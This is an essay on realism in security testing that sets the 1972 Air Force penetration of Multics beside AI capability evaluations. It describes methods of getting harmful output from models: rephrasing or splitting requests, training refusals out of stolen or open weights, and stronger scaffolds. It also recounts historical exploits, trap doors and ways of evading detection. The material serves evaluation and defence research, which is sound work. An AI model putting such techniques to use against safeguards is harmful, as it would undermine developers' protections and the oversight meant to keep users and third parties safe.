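# Realistic attackers in security testing: the 1972 Multics evaluation and AI capability evaluations

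## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Penetration testing is attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a hostile person does. An early case is the US Air Force's test of Multics, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973. Multics was a time-sharing operating system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had designed from the start to keep its users' data apart. Few systems of its day were more secure, but the Air Force team broke into it. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes the test, in which the team tried to keep to the conditions a real attacker would have faced.

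AI developers and governments now run capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, for a related purpose. The evaluations discussed here test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Testers rarely have exactly the means that an attacker would have. Did the Air Force's rule of realism produce knowledge that AI testers miss when they have fewer means than an attacker? Testers sometimes have more means than an attacker, and their results then overstate what the attacker could do.

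### A shared computer and a test of it

In the early 1970s a large computer cost millions of dollars, so many people shared one. Under this arrangement, called time-sharing, each user sat at a terminal, and the operating system switched the processor between users fast enough that each seemed to have the machine to themselves. Time-sharing becomes a security problem when some files on the machine are military secrets and some users have no clearance to read them. The secret files and the uncleared users' programs share the same memory and disks, and only the operating system's rules about who may read what keep them apart. An enemy agent with an ordinary account would therefore look for a mistake in those rules or in the code that enforces them.

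A penetration test of such a machine is an authorised attempt to do the same thing. The testers log in, look for flaws and try to read or change a file that the system should deny them. Before they start, someone must decide what they may know and use. Commercial testers today distinguish a white-box test, in which the owner gives them background information about the system, from a black-box test, in which they begin with little more than the company's name. An attacker specification is a more detailed written statement of the access, knowledge, skill, tools, time and money that the assumed attacker has. Some certification schemes assign points to each item.

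The realism guideline is that a tester should work with the access, means and constraints of a specified real attacker. It rules out both advantages and handicaps that the attacker would not have. For example, a tester who asks the system's administrator for a password has help that the attacker would lack, and a tester whose manager ends the job after two days may have far less time than the attacker.

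### A capability evaluation, step by step

The Air Force tested a target, whereas a capability evaluation mostly tests something an attacker might use, against a stand-in target that the evaluators set up. Evaluators choose tasks, set up the model, score the results and compare the score with a threshold. A small study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows the first three steps clearly. The models are long out of date and the tasks were not especially dangerous, but evaluations still follow the same basic procedure.

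METR first assembled 195 tasks in twelve families. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a simple website, solving very easy hacking puzzles and answering difficult science questions using the web. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities would use tasks that test those capabilities more directly, such as finding an unknown flaw in software or working through a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks.

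The configuration is everything about the model and its surroundings that the evaluators can choose. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. For tasks that take many steps, an important part of the system is the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it plan, run tools, read the results and try again. METR's simplest scaffold gave the model a short prompt and two tools, a command line and a Python interpreter. Its most elaborate one added tools for browsing and editing files, had the model propose eight possible actions at every step, and used a second trained model to pick the best. METR also limited each task to 500,000 tokens (the word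 fragments that a model reads and writes).

Evaluators can change the model as well as its surroundings. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it can sharpen a skill or weaken a habit of refusing. Elicitation is the general term for getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through prompts, tools, training or more compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

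METR scored a model by the share of tasks it completed, with some weighting between task families. GPT-4 scored 5% with the simplest scaffold before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 release scored 30% with that scaffold and 38% with the most elaborate one, although the difference was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. A score therefore describes a particular combination of model and scaffold, and "GPT-4 scored 30%" is incomplete unless the scaffold is named. Some evaluations score people instead. An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who do not on the same task, so the evaluators must also choose how skilled the participants should be.

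Last, the evaluators compare the result with a risk threshold, a limit that triggers some action once a model crosses it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the "if-then commitments" that many developers have adopted. For example, a developer may commit to tightening its security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to make a biological weapon. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them, without human help, across many well-defended real systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) places the model above this threshold and includes the configuration in the finding, saying that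 Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access".

### Four ways to reach a model

An attacker has a configuration too, and much of it depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Access is usually through a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's computers and the user sends requests through an app or through an API, which lets the user's own software send them. In this setting, the developer can apply safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a deployed model from helping with harm: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and bans on suspicious accounts. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

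Some developers also sell hosted fine-tuning. The customer supplies training data, and the developer trains a copy of the model on it and keeps that copy on its own machines. This changes the model, but only in the ways the service permits. In its study, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered a single kind of training. METR thought full access might have given substantially stronger results.

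Full access means having the weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer's filters and account bans no longer apply, and whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall the model once copies exist. However, Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models available to attackers were a little under a year behind the leading closed models in capability at the end of 2025.

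Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would avoid that trade-off. They would have one of the most capable models in existence and the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not hold against the most sophisticated attackers.

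Unlike the public, evaluators inside a laboratory can also test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals that the laboratory keeps for testing. This lets them assess separately whether the model can do something harmful and whether its safeguards stop a user from getting it to do so. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in both forms on running a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained version refused. If Anthropic had tested only the fully trained version, it would have learned something about the safeguards but very little about the capability. Products can also share a model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

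### What a success and a failure prove

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the test shows that the model can do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound because the model can do at least this much. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports a recent example. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had crossed the critical cyber threshold. Similarly, a penetration test shows that a system is insecure once the testers have read a file that the system should have denied them.

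Success in a test proves that a model has a capability, but failure rules it out only for the configuration tested, because another configuration might have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then put the same model into a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Song and colleagues conclude more generally that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

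A success shows that the model can do the task when the testers use it, and the testers may be experts with a helpful-only model. It does not show whether a particular attacker could get the same result, or whether the skill would carry over from a stand-in target to a real one. A failure can be substantial evidence that the attacker would also fail, if the tester was stronger than the attacker in every way that matters. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* builds a method on this idea. The developer replaces the attacker it worries about with a "bounding adversary", a tester who is at least as dangerous, so the attacker presumably cannot do anything the tester cannot.

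Barnett and Thiergart accept the reasoning but doubt that evaluators meet the condition. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the intelligence service of a large state, and that any advantage based on exclusive access disappears if the weights leak. The Air Force's rule of realism also requires testers to match the attacker, whereas a bounding adversary may exceed the attacker by any amount. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes a related case for testing models before safeguards are added, to estimate the harm that an adversary with unrestricted access could cause.

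### The elicitation gap

The distance between a test and an attack can be written as a subtraction. Let S stand for the score that a model reaches on a fixed set of tasks in a given configuration. Then:

elicitation gap = S(attacker's configuration) − S(test configuration)

The gap is positive if the test underestimated what the model can do for this attacker, and negative if the test overestimated it. METR uses the term for what further effort adds to a model's performance, which is normally positive. The gap can also be negative here because the comparison is with a particular attacker.

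Suppose evaluators give a model 50 hacking tasks, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of them.

| Who uses the model | Configuration | Tasks solved | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Helpful-only version, simple scaffold, one attempt per task | 20 of 50 | 40% | – |
| Skilled group | Stolen weights, refusals trained away, better scaffold, ten attempts per task | 30 of 50 | 60% | +20 points |
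| Novice | Hosted service with all safeguards on | 5 of 50 | 10% | −30 points |

The test puts the model below the 50% line. This is correct for the novice, by a wide margin, but wrong for the skilled group. The model and the test are the same in both cases, so the gap has no defined value until an attacker specification states which attacker is meant.

In practice, evaluators know only their own score, since real attackers do not publish theirs. They can estimate an attacker's score by running the model again in a configuration that resembles the attacker's. The AI Security Institute says elicitation experiments can help with this, because malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford. Alternatively, evaluators can leave a safety margin below the threshold. METR suggested one to allow for improvements that outsiders might make, particularly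 with stolen weights.

Underestimates and overestimates can both do harm. After an underestimate, a developer may release a model with too little protection. After an overestimate, it may withhold the model from people who would have used it to repair flaws, or direct its effort at an attacker who posed little threat. Both errors can also occur in one evaluation. In the example, the testers had a model without refusals, which the novice lacked, but they had only one attempt at each task, while the skilled group had ten. A total error near zero could therefore hide two large errors that cancel, and they would stop cancelling if the attacker changed.

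## How the Air Force team tested Multics

### Why the Pentagon wanted a single machine

The Air Force Data Services Center supplied computing to users across the Pentagon, whose work ranged from unclassified to top secret. The military kept those levels apart by giving each its own computer. Everyone who used a machine needed clearance for the most secret material on it, and operators could switch it to another level only after a slow procedure to clear every attached device. An Air Force panel estimated that these arrangements might cost the service an extra $100 million a year. The data centre wanted one time-sharing system that could hold several levels at once.

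The plan depended on the operating system, and testers had already broken into several, including IBM's OS/360. Karger and Schell believed that patches could not repair them. Multics looked more promising. Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's computer business, was selling Multics, and an Air Force study had picked it as a candidate in February 1972. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen its security. According to *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell's 2002 retrospective on the test, Honeywell at first declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. The Air Force ran the test to get evidence that Honeywell was wrong.

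The team therefore needed only a few convincing break-ins, not a complete list of flaws. Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, and Roger Schell, a major, worked at the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts, with support from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. Their target was the Honeywell 645, which then ran Multics. Honeywell was about to replace it with a new model, the 6180.

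### The ground rule

The team thought it likely that the design of Multics was sound but that its builders had implemented it unevenly. They divided its protections into hardware, software and procedures (the handling of passwords, for example) and set out to find one flaw in each area. They had less than half of one person's time for the work. For each attack, they suspected a weakness, confirmed it existed, practised exploiting it on a Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center in New York State, and then ran the attack on the machine at MIT.

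Karger and Schell write that they tried to work with "the same type of ground rules under which a real agent would operate". By this they meant that, in each penetration, they would try to take or alter sensitive system data without the maintenance or administrative staff detecting it. The rule covered what an agent would want and the need to stay hidden, but it did not list the tools, skill or money an agent would have. Karger and Schell describe their own resources elsewhere in the report, mostly where they account for the cost.

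The word "realism" came later. Charles Palmer of IBM wrote in a 2001 article, *Ethical Hacking*, that the team had worked "under a guideline of realism", so that the results would represent "the kinds of access that an intruder could potentially achieve". This paraphrase is fair, but it shifts the emphasis to how far an intruder could get. A noisy break-in that alerted every operator would satisfy Palmer's version but not the original rule.

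### What the testers had and what they went without

The table compares the team's means with those of the foreign agent they had in mind.

| | The Air Force team | Compared with a foreign agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Remote use of the MIT machine, on purchased computer time | About the same |
| Knowledge of the code | Manuals and public system listings | About the same |
| Place to rehearse | A second Multics machine, with privileged accounts | Probably better |
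| Skill | By their own estimate, a recent computer science graduate with nine months on Multics | The same or worse |
| Physical entry | None | Worse |
| Phone taps | None | Worse |
| Freedom to do damage | None | Worse |

The team left out physical entry because nobody disputed that it would work. The machine room was not secure, and the communication lines carried unencrypted data. The Air Force would have learned nothing about Multics itself by breaking in that way.

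The ban on damage came from a second ground rule, that the test should cause no real harm. The team kept its attack programs encrypted except when running them, and stored the printed listings in a safe approved for top secret papers. It also delayed publishing its report until the flaws described there had been repaired. An agent would also have hidden such programs, but would have had no reason to limit their use.

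After the test, a story circulated that the break-ins had worked only because the team had special access. In their retrospective, Karger and Schell reply that they used no privileged accounts on the MIT machine or on a Honeywell machine in Phoenix where the Air Force also bought time. Both sites routinely sold computer time, and any user at MIT could read the Multics source code. The team did use privileged accounts at Rome, but only to show that an attacker could debug an attack on a duplicate system. It used others at the Pentagon to check whether a planted program had arrived.

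Karger and Schell knew Multics unusually well because both had worked on its development team at MIT, Karger as an undergraduate and Schell as a doctoral student. They had left months before anyone considered the test. Schell's thesis was on dynamic reconfiguration, which meant changing the hardware that Multics used while the system was running. Tom Van Vleck, who helped design Multics and wrote its password system, remembers Schell in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* as one of the brightest and hardest-working graduate students on the project.

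The estimate of nine months' experience may be right for writing the attacks but too low for deciding where to look. Each attack began with a guess about a weakness, and Schell had worked on the inside of the system. People from several organisations had worked on Multics, so a foreign service could perhaps have recruited someone with a similar background, but the team's cost figures do not include the time and money that would have taken.

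The team also had the advantage of a machine to rehearse on. According to Van Vleck, the 645 Multics system at Rome was only the second sold, and it belonged to the Air Force. An agent could have bought time in Phoenix to practise, but only with an ordinary account and where Honeywell's staff might notice.

### How the break-ins worked

Multics kept programs and data in units called segments. Each segment a user could reach had a descriptor that gave its location and the user's rights to it, such as reading, writing or executing. The processor had to check these rights in the descriptor at every reference to the segment.

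Multics also sorted software into eight rings. The supervisor, the most privileged part of the operating system, ran in ring 0, and users' programs ran in outer rings. A program in an outer ring could call the supervisor only through fixed entry points called gates. The processor also had two modes. In slave mode, the normal one, it would not execute certain instructions. In master mode, it executed any instruction without checking access rights.

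The team first wanted to know whether ageing or faulty components might let secret data leak. They wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background of an ordinary session at MIT and once a minute attempted something the hardware should have refused. It found no failed components in 1,100 hours of running, but while experimenting with it, the team noticed a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check.

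The sequence depended on an "execute" instruction, which tells the processor to carry out another instruction stored somewhere else. If the execute instruction, the other instruction and a pointer to the data were in exactly the right places, the processor would read or write the data regardless of what the descriptor allowed. With a slightly different layout, the processor checked the descriptor correctly. Honeywell told the team informally that a modification to MIT's machine had introduced the error, and that engineers had then made the same change at every other site. The 1,100 hours of testing had provided good evidence against random failures but almost none against this kind of error, which occurred only when someone arranged the instructions in that particular way.

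**The argument validation flaw.** When a program calls the supervisor, it passes arguments, which are pointers to where the supervisor should find data or leave a result. The supervisor can write in places that the user cannot, so the system must first check that the user is allowed to write to the given location. On the 645, a software routine did this check.

In February 1973 the team found a way to bypass the routine that checked arguments for the supervisor. The processor had an addressing feature that moved a pointer forward each time a program followed it. An attacker could use this to build an argument that led to a different place the second time it was followed. The checking routine followed the argument first and correctly found that the user was allowed to change the segment there. The supervisor then followed the same argument to a protected segment and wrote to it.

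Van Vleck adds that the team reached the supervisor through an obsolete gate left over from a student's thesis project. The gate still handled its arguments, and the team used it to make the supervisor alter its own code.

**The unlocked stack base.** A stack is where a program keeps temporary data. On the 645, a register called the stack base held the number of the segment containing the stack. The designers originally locked this register so that only master-mode code could change it, and parts of the supervisor relied on it always pointing to a safe place to write.

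After MIT opened Multics to users, the developers unlocked the stack base register because the lock made some programming languages hard to implement. They started searching the supervisor for code that still assumed the lock but did not finish. The Air Force team guessed that a search through so much code would have missed something, and they were right. A master-mode error handler still saved data wherever the register pointed. An attacker could point the register at a protected location and trigger an error, and the handler would write values of the attacker's choosing there. The attacker could then use those values to run their own instructions in master mode.

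An ordinary account was enough to exploit this flaw, but the guess that led to its discovery relied on knowledge of the design's history. A newcomer might have found the same code by reading the listings, but someone who knew that the developers had once locked the register would have had a much better idea of what to look for.

The team set out to find one flaw in the software and found three. The third was in how programs entered master mode. The team confirmed that this flaw existed but did not build a working tool to exploit it.

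### Staying hidden

An attacker who can write one word in a protected segment still needs tools to exploit that access. The Multics developers had repair commands that could read or change any word in the system. Only maintenance staff could run these commands, and every change appeared on the operator's console. The team used the software flaws it had found to build equivalent tools that any user could run and that printed nothing on the console. It also minimized the time spent in an abnormal state, because an interruption at the wrong moment could crash the system and expose the attack.

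The team could use these tools to forge a user's identity. Multics recorded who each user was at login and used that record to decide what they could access. It kept the record in a protected segment that users were not supposed to be able to change. The team overwrote its own entry with the name of someone who had greater rights. It could then open and change that person's files with ordinary commands, and any log of those actions would have named the wrong person.

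The team also copied MIT's password file, although Karger and Schell say it had little value to an attacker who could already reach everything else. Van Vleck, whose code had scrambled the passwords, describes how the team recovered them. His program treated each password as a number, squared it and threw away some of the digits. An error in the compiler, which translated the program into machine instructions, made the program square large numbers incorrectly. The team had to build tables to allow for the faulty arithmetic, but then needed to try only a few hundred possibilities for each password. At a meeting at Honeywell, they handed Van Vleck a slip of paper with his password on it.

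Multics also stored the date each segment last changed, so a careful administrator might notice a recent date on a file that should not have changed. The team wrote a program that restored the old date.

The team's last step was to make its access permanent with a trap door, a hidden piece of code that lets its author back in. They planted it in a supervisor routine on the 645 that checked device names. The trap door did nothing until someone supplied a secret key, so ordinary testing was very unlikely to trigger it. Honeywell never distributed it because the 645 was being phased out.

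The team then tried again, planting a trap door on the new 6180 that MIT used to develop Multics, and this time Honeywell distributed it. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell report that they confirmed that the trap door had reached the data centre's machine in the basement of the Pentagon. They had disabled it, in keeping with the rule against harm, but changing one instruction would have made it work. They only hinted at it in their 1974 report. About a year after publication, staff auditing security at General Motors, another Multics customer, found the trap door because it had returned an unusual error code.

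The Pentagon trap door best shows what the ground rule contributed. A tester looking only for flaws could have stopped after reading a protected file. Because the team asked what an agent would do next, it discovered that an agent could alter the software at MIT and let the manufacturer deliver it to the Pentagon, without attacking the Pentagon's machine. The team also noted that an agent could hide a trap door in the compiler, which would then insert it into the operating system and into later versions of itself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in a 1984 lecture, crediting the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".

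The attacks crashed the MIT machine more than once, and an agent could not have relied on the staff to overlook that. However, the staff attributed one crash to a disk error. The machine often failed for reasons unrelated to attacks, so a crash did not reveal an attacker unless someone investigated it. For several years afterwards, people from the MIT site contacted Karger and Schell about unexplained crashes, in case a forgotten trap door was responsible.

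### What the test cost, and what it left out

Karger and Schell estimated that the tasks took a total of 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They divided each task into finding the weakness, confirming it by gaining some unauthorised access, and turning it into a convenient tool. They had to estimate because nobody had kept exact accounts, but they believed that the true totals were no higher. Their estimates leave out the subverter and the work of unscrambling the passwords, which they did not consider necessary for breaking in.

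The Air Force team added that costs several hundred times as large would still be nominal to a foreign agent. Three hundred times the team's costs would be about $470,000 for computing and 77,000 hours of labour, or nearly forty people working for a year. A large intelligence service could afford that for access to top secret files. The team had therefore tested Multics against an agent with a tiny budget.

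The team's limits made its successful break-ins more convincing. If two officers working part-time could take over the system without entering the building or tapping a phone, a well-funded intelligence service presumably could too. The argument is weaker where the team had an advantage over such a service, namely Schell's knowledge and the machine at Rome. But the team's budget was so small that an agent with more money could plausibly make up for both.

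The low budget also kept the team's list of flaws short. They stopped looking once they had an example in each area, and they did not examine input and output, the management of running programs, or the administrative parts of the system. Karger and Schell wrote that a "tiger team" of experts could not prove a system free of flaws, and they repeated the point in 2002. Schell later argued against relying on such teams to judge whether a system was secure.

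Other people soon found flaws that the team had not reported. In 1973, researchers at MIT audited the supervisor for cases in which it checked a value and then used it after a user could have changed it. They found at least eight exploitable cases, according to *B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck's history of Multics security. The argument validation flaw was of the same general type. The researchers searched the code systematically, without posing as attackers, and found more flaws of this type than the Air Force team had.

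MIT also kept its own list of security problems. *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) describes more than twenty that still needed at least some work in the version of Multics then running at MIT. One gate, meant for reading performance statistics, could reveal passwords as people typed them. Another problem let someone who submitted a deck of punched cards place a link in another user's directory, and the link could make that user's account run the attacker's commands at login. More than a fifth of the procedures in ring 0 had come from an old compiler that could defeat the new hardware's checks on pointers.

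The list emphasizes different problems from the Air Force report. Many of its entries concern ways to crash the system or slow it down for others, which would matter to a university computing service but would usually be of little use to a spy. Tampering with the record of when files changed appears near the end as "a secondary issue", although it was part of the main job for an agent trying to remain undetected. Saltzer and Hunt also note that an attacker needed no special tools to do this, because a standard Multics function would reset the dates for anyone allowed to modify the directory.

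Schell received a copy of this revision, dated February 1974. The tests had ended the previous June, so his copy does not show that he had inside information while the team was attacking Multics. But an earlier revision had existed since February 1973, so developers were keeping a private record of known holes during at least part of the test.

### The verdict, and how the developers saw it

Karger and Schell concluded that nobody could certify Multics as secure, and that the Air Force should not use it where people without clearance shared a machine with secret files. They also judged it significantly better than other systems of the time. They thought that with some improvements it could be used in a "benign" environment, where every user had at least a secret clearance and the Air Force restricted access to the machine. For more open environments, they wanted Honeywell to rebuild the system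 around a security kernel, a small core that would control all access to data and that experts could prove correct.

The new hardware, the 6180, removed the flaws that the team had found on the 645, partly because it enforced the rings in hardware, but it was not enough to make Multics secure. An Air Force analyst crashed the new machine by accident at the first login, when one of the subverter's tests triggered a hardware fault. The team examined the 6180 only briefly, but also found that Multics was not using the call limiter, a feature meant to stop outside programs from jumping into the middle of a supervisor routine. Saltzer and Hunt list the same problem and report that programmers had begun to correct it.

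The test achieved its immediate purpose. Honeywell added controls that labelled files and users by clearance level, and shipped them to every customer in the standard product. The Pentagon data centre eventually installed six Multics machines, two of which held material at more than one level. Everyone who used the machines with classified material had a clearance. The US government's National Computer Security Center gave Multics a B2 rating in 1985, the third highest of its seven grades at the time. The Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work in 1976, while the kernel was still being designed, and the kernel never reached customers.

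In a press release carried by a Phoenix newspaper in 1973, Honeywell said that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the security of Multics. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell call this false. Even if Honeywell had fixed every flaw in the report, it would have dealt only with the ones a small team had happened to find.

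The Multics developers accepted that the break-ins were real, but at first drew a milder conclusion from them than Karger and Schell did. In the memo accompanying the 1974 list, Jerome Saltzer of MIT wrote that none of the known holes was a fundamental design error, calling them "relatively simple implementation goofs" and local slips that programmers could fix on a schedule. Karger and Schell would have agreed about many of the individual flaws, and had blamed the hardware bypass on careless engineering. The two sides disagreed about whether fixing such flaws one at a time would ever make the system secure. Van Vleck writes that the penetration exercises persuaded the developers that it would not. By his account, they came to believe that Multics needed a convincing proof of its security, and that such a proof was impractical while so much unrelated code remained in ring 0.

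Van Vleck also quotes a 1965 paper by the system's designers, which stated that Multics "does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage". The Air Force had therefore chosen a kind of attacker that the designers had said Multics did not guard against. This was fair for a machine in the Pentagon, but the break-ins did not show that Multics had failed by its designers' own standard. A university that wanted to keep students out of one another's files would have needed a different test.

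The accounts also conflict on two facts. In the article about the break-in, Van Vleck writes that the team's attack led Saltzer and his colleague Michael Schroeder to propose the ring hardware of the 6180. But his later history cites a 1971 description of that hardware, written before the test began, so the attack may have confirmed the need for the change but cannot have prompted it. He also writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell name the routine in which they planted one, describe how it reached the Pentagon, and cite an account on the Multics developers' own website of its discovery at General Motors. Their version is much better supported on this point.

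## How to specify an attacker

The Air Force's ground rule referred to the attacker only as "a real agent", so if the team had failed, nobody could have said which attackers Multics would keep out. Calling an attacker "realistic" doesn't settle the question, since a bored student and a foreign intelligence service are both real. Security evaluators therefore began to write down their assumptions about the attacker, and later assigned numbers to those assumptions.

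### Starting from the attacker or from the system's design

The Multics team used only means that an agent could obtain, such as public manuals and listings. A few years later, a graduate class at the University of Michigan instead based its choice of means on what the system was supposed to withstand.

*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues) describes how twelve students attacked the time-sharing system that served about 25,000 accounts at their university. The university's Computing Center invited the attack and gave the students all the system documentation and code listings. Its staff also lectured on the parts they looked after and offered to answer reasonable questions. The staff gave more help than an ordinary user would have had because they had designed the system to be secure even against users with all the documentation and listings.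 A test that withheld these would not have tested that goal.

In other respects the students had modest means, with ordinary accounts, one semester and no formal experience of breaking into systems. The study excluded physical entry and deceiving people. The main goal was to read or change other people's files, and crashing the system was secondary.

The students gained complete control in several ways. One used a flaw in how system routines handled the list of addresses where they were to write results for a user's program. A routine checked that every address lay in the user's storage before it began work, but the list was also in the user's storage, so the routine could overwrite it after the check. The students called a routine that read a line from a file and returned the line's number and length. They had it write the line number over the address meant for the length, and chose a number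 that matched a protected location. The routine then wrote the length to that location. Changing a single bit in the protected area could turn off the protection system. The Multics argument validation flaw similarly let an attacker change where an argument led after the supervisor had checked it.

The students' extra help affects how much each result proves. Their break-ins show that the system did not meet its design goal, but not that a typical student could have broken in. Hebbard and colleagues thought that exploiting such a flaw required intimate knowledge of the system's internals. But the file system withstood every direct attack, which is better evidence of its strength than if the attackers had only had a user's manual.

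### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Michigan staff were applying an old rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. Many people must know a design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and easy to change. In a penetration test, the rule means giving the testers the design documents but not the passwords.

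Until shortly before the test, the Michigan system had relied on secrecy alone to prevent tampering with the area of memory that held each user's privileges. Hebbard and colleagues considered this unacceptable at a university, where breaking into computers had become "something of a recreational activity". Karger and Schell similarly argued that concealing known flaws would not deter a sophisticated attacker and could delay a proper solution.

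Many real attackers know little about the design of the systems they attack, so the principle can seem to conflict with the realism guideline. The conflict is smaller when the test is short, because a patient attacker may spend months collecting and studying documents, while a tester may have two weeks. Giving the tester the documents at the start makes up for some of the missing time.

### Five factors and a score

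The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. It replaced the American scheme under which Multics had received its B2 rating. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme builds on the Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (Common Criteria, 2022), an evaluator rates the "attack potential" an attack requires by grading five factors and adding up the points. The values below are from the 2022 edition; ISO (2026) published a new edition in May 2026.

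| Factor | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | General knowledge of this type of product and of attack methods | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
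| Window of opportunity | Access to the product, and the risk of detection during it | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack cannot work |
| Equipment | Hardware and software for the attack | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Expertise and knowledge of the target are separate because a person can be an expert on operating systems but know nothing about Multics. Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, "sensitive" if only certain teams inside the company have it, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. For the window of opportunity, "easy" means less than a day of access, "moderate" less than a month, and "difficult" a month or more. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can readily download. Specialised equipment includes longer attack programs that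 the attacker has to write. Bespoke equipment may be very expensive or have restricted distribution.

An attacker with Basic potential could carry out an attack that totals 0 to 9 points. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A higher score means a harder attack and a stronger product. A vendor can seek certification at one of five levels of vulnerability assessment. The first two require the product to resist attackers with Basic potential, and the fifth requires it to resist attackers with High potential. The product fails if even one successful attack scores too low for the level sought.

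The scale departs from Kerckhoffs's principle by giving a product credit for its developer's secrecy. An attack that depends on critical information scores 11 for that factor alone, which is enough to lift it out of the Basic band. The product loses that credit if the information leaks.

Common Criteria gives a short example in which an attacker guesses a colleague's pass number. The system's rules allow 5,026 four-digit numbers, and the terminal accepts about one guess a minute, so an average attack takes about 42 hours. The manual gives this attack a total score of 1. But it also describes access to the terminal as "easy", and its own table gives one point for that, so a total of 2 would be at least as good.

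### Scoring the Multics break-ins

The Multics test came long before the Common Criteria, but its records are detailed enough for an evaluator to score the test under those criteria. The score depends on whether the evaluator counts the whole exercise or only the easiest way in.

| Factor | The whole exercise | Points | The cheapest single break-in | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 257 hours, or just over six weeks full-time | 7 | At most 86 hours, or just over two weeks | 4 |
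| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | **Moderate** | **15** | **Basic** | **8** |
| **Total if the testers were experts** | **Moderate** | **18** | **Enhanced-Basic** | **11** |

Each entry involves a judgement.

- **Elapsed time.** The team's estimate of 257 hours covers at least three working break-ins, so the cheapest cannot have taken more than a third of it. An evaluator who counted calendar time instead would note that the project lasted fifteen months. That would score 19 and put the whole exercise at 27, Beyond High. Hours of work are the better measure here, because the team worked part-time and an agent would not have had to.
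- **Expertise.** "Proficient" follows the team's own estimate of the skill required.
- **Knowledge of the target.** Any user at MIT could read the source code. However, one break-in began with the knowledge that the developers had once locked the stack base register. If that counted as restricted information, it would add 3 points to that route.
- **Window of opportunity.** The team rehearsed on another machine, so the final attacks at MIT presumably needed less than a day of access. "Unlimited" would be wrong because it implies no risk of detection, and a crash could have left evidence in the memory dump.
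- **Equipment.** The team wrote substantial tools for reading and changing protected memory, which count as specialised. An attacker who only wanted to read one protected file could have used a short program.

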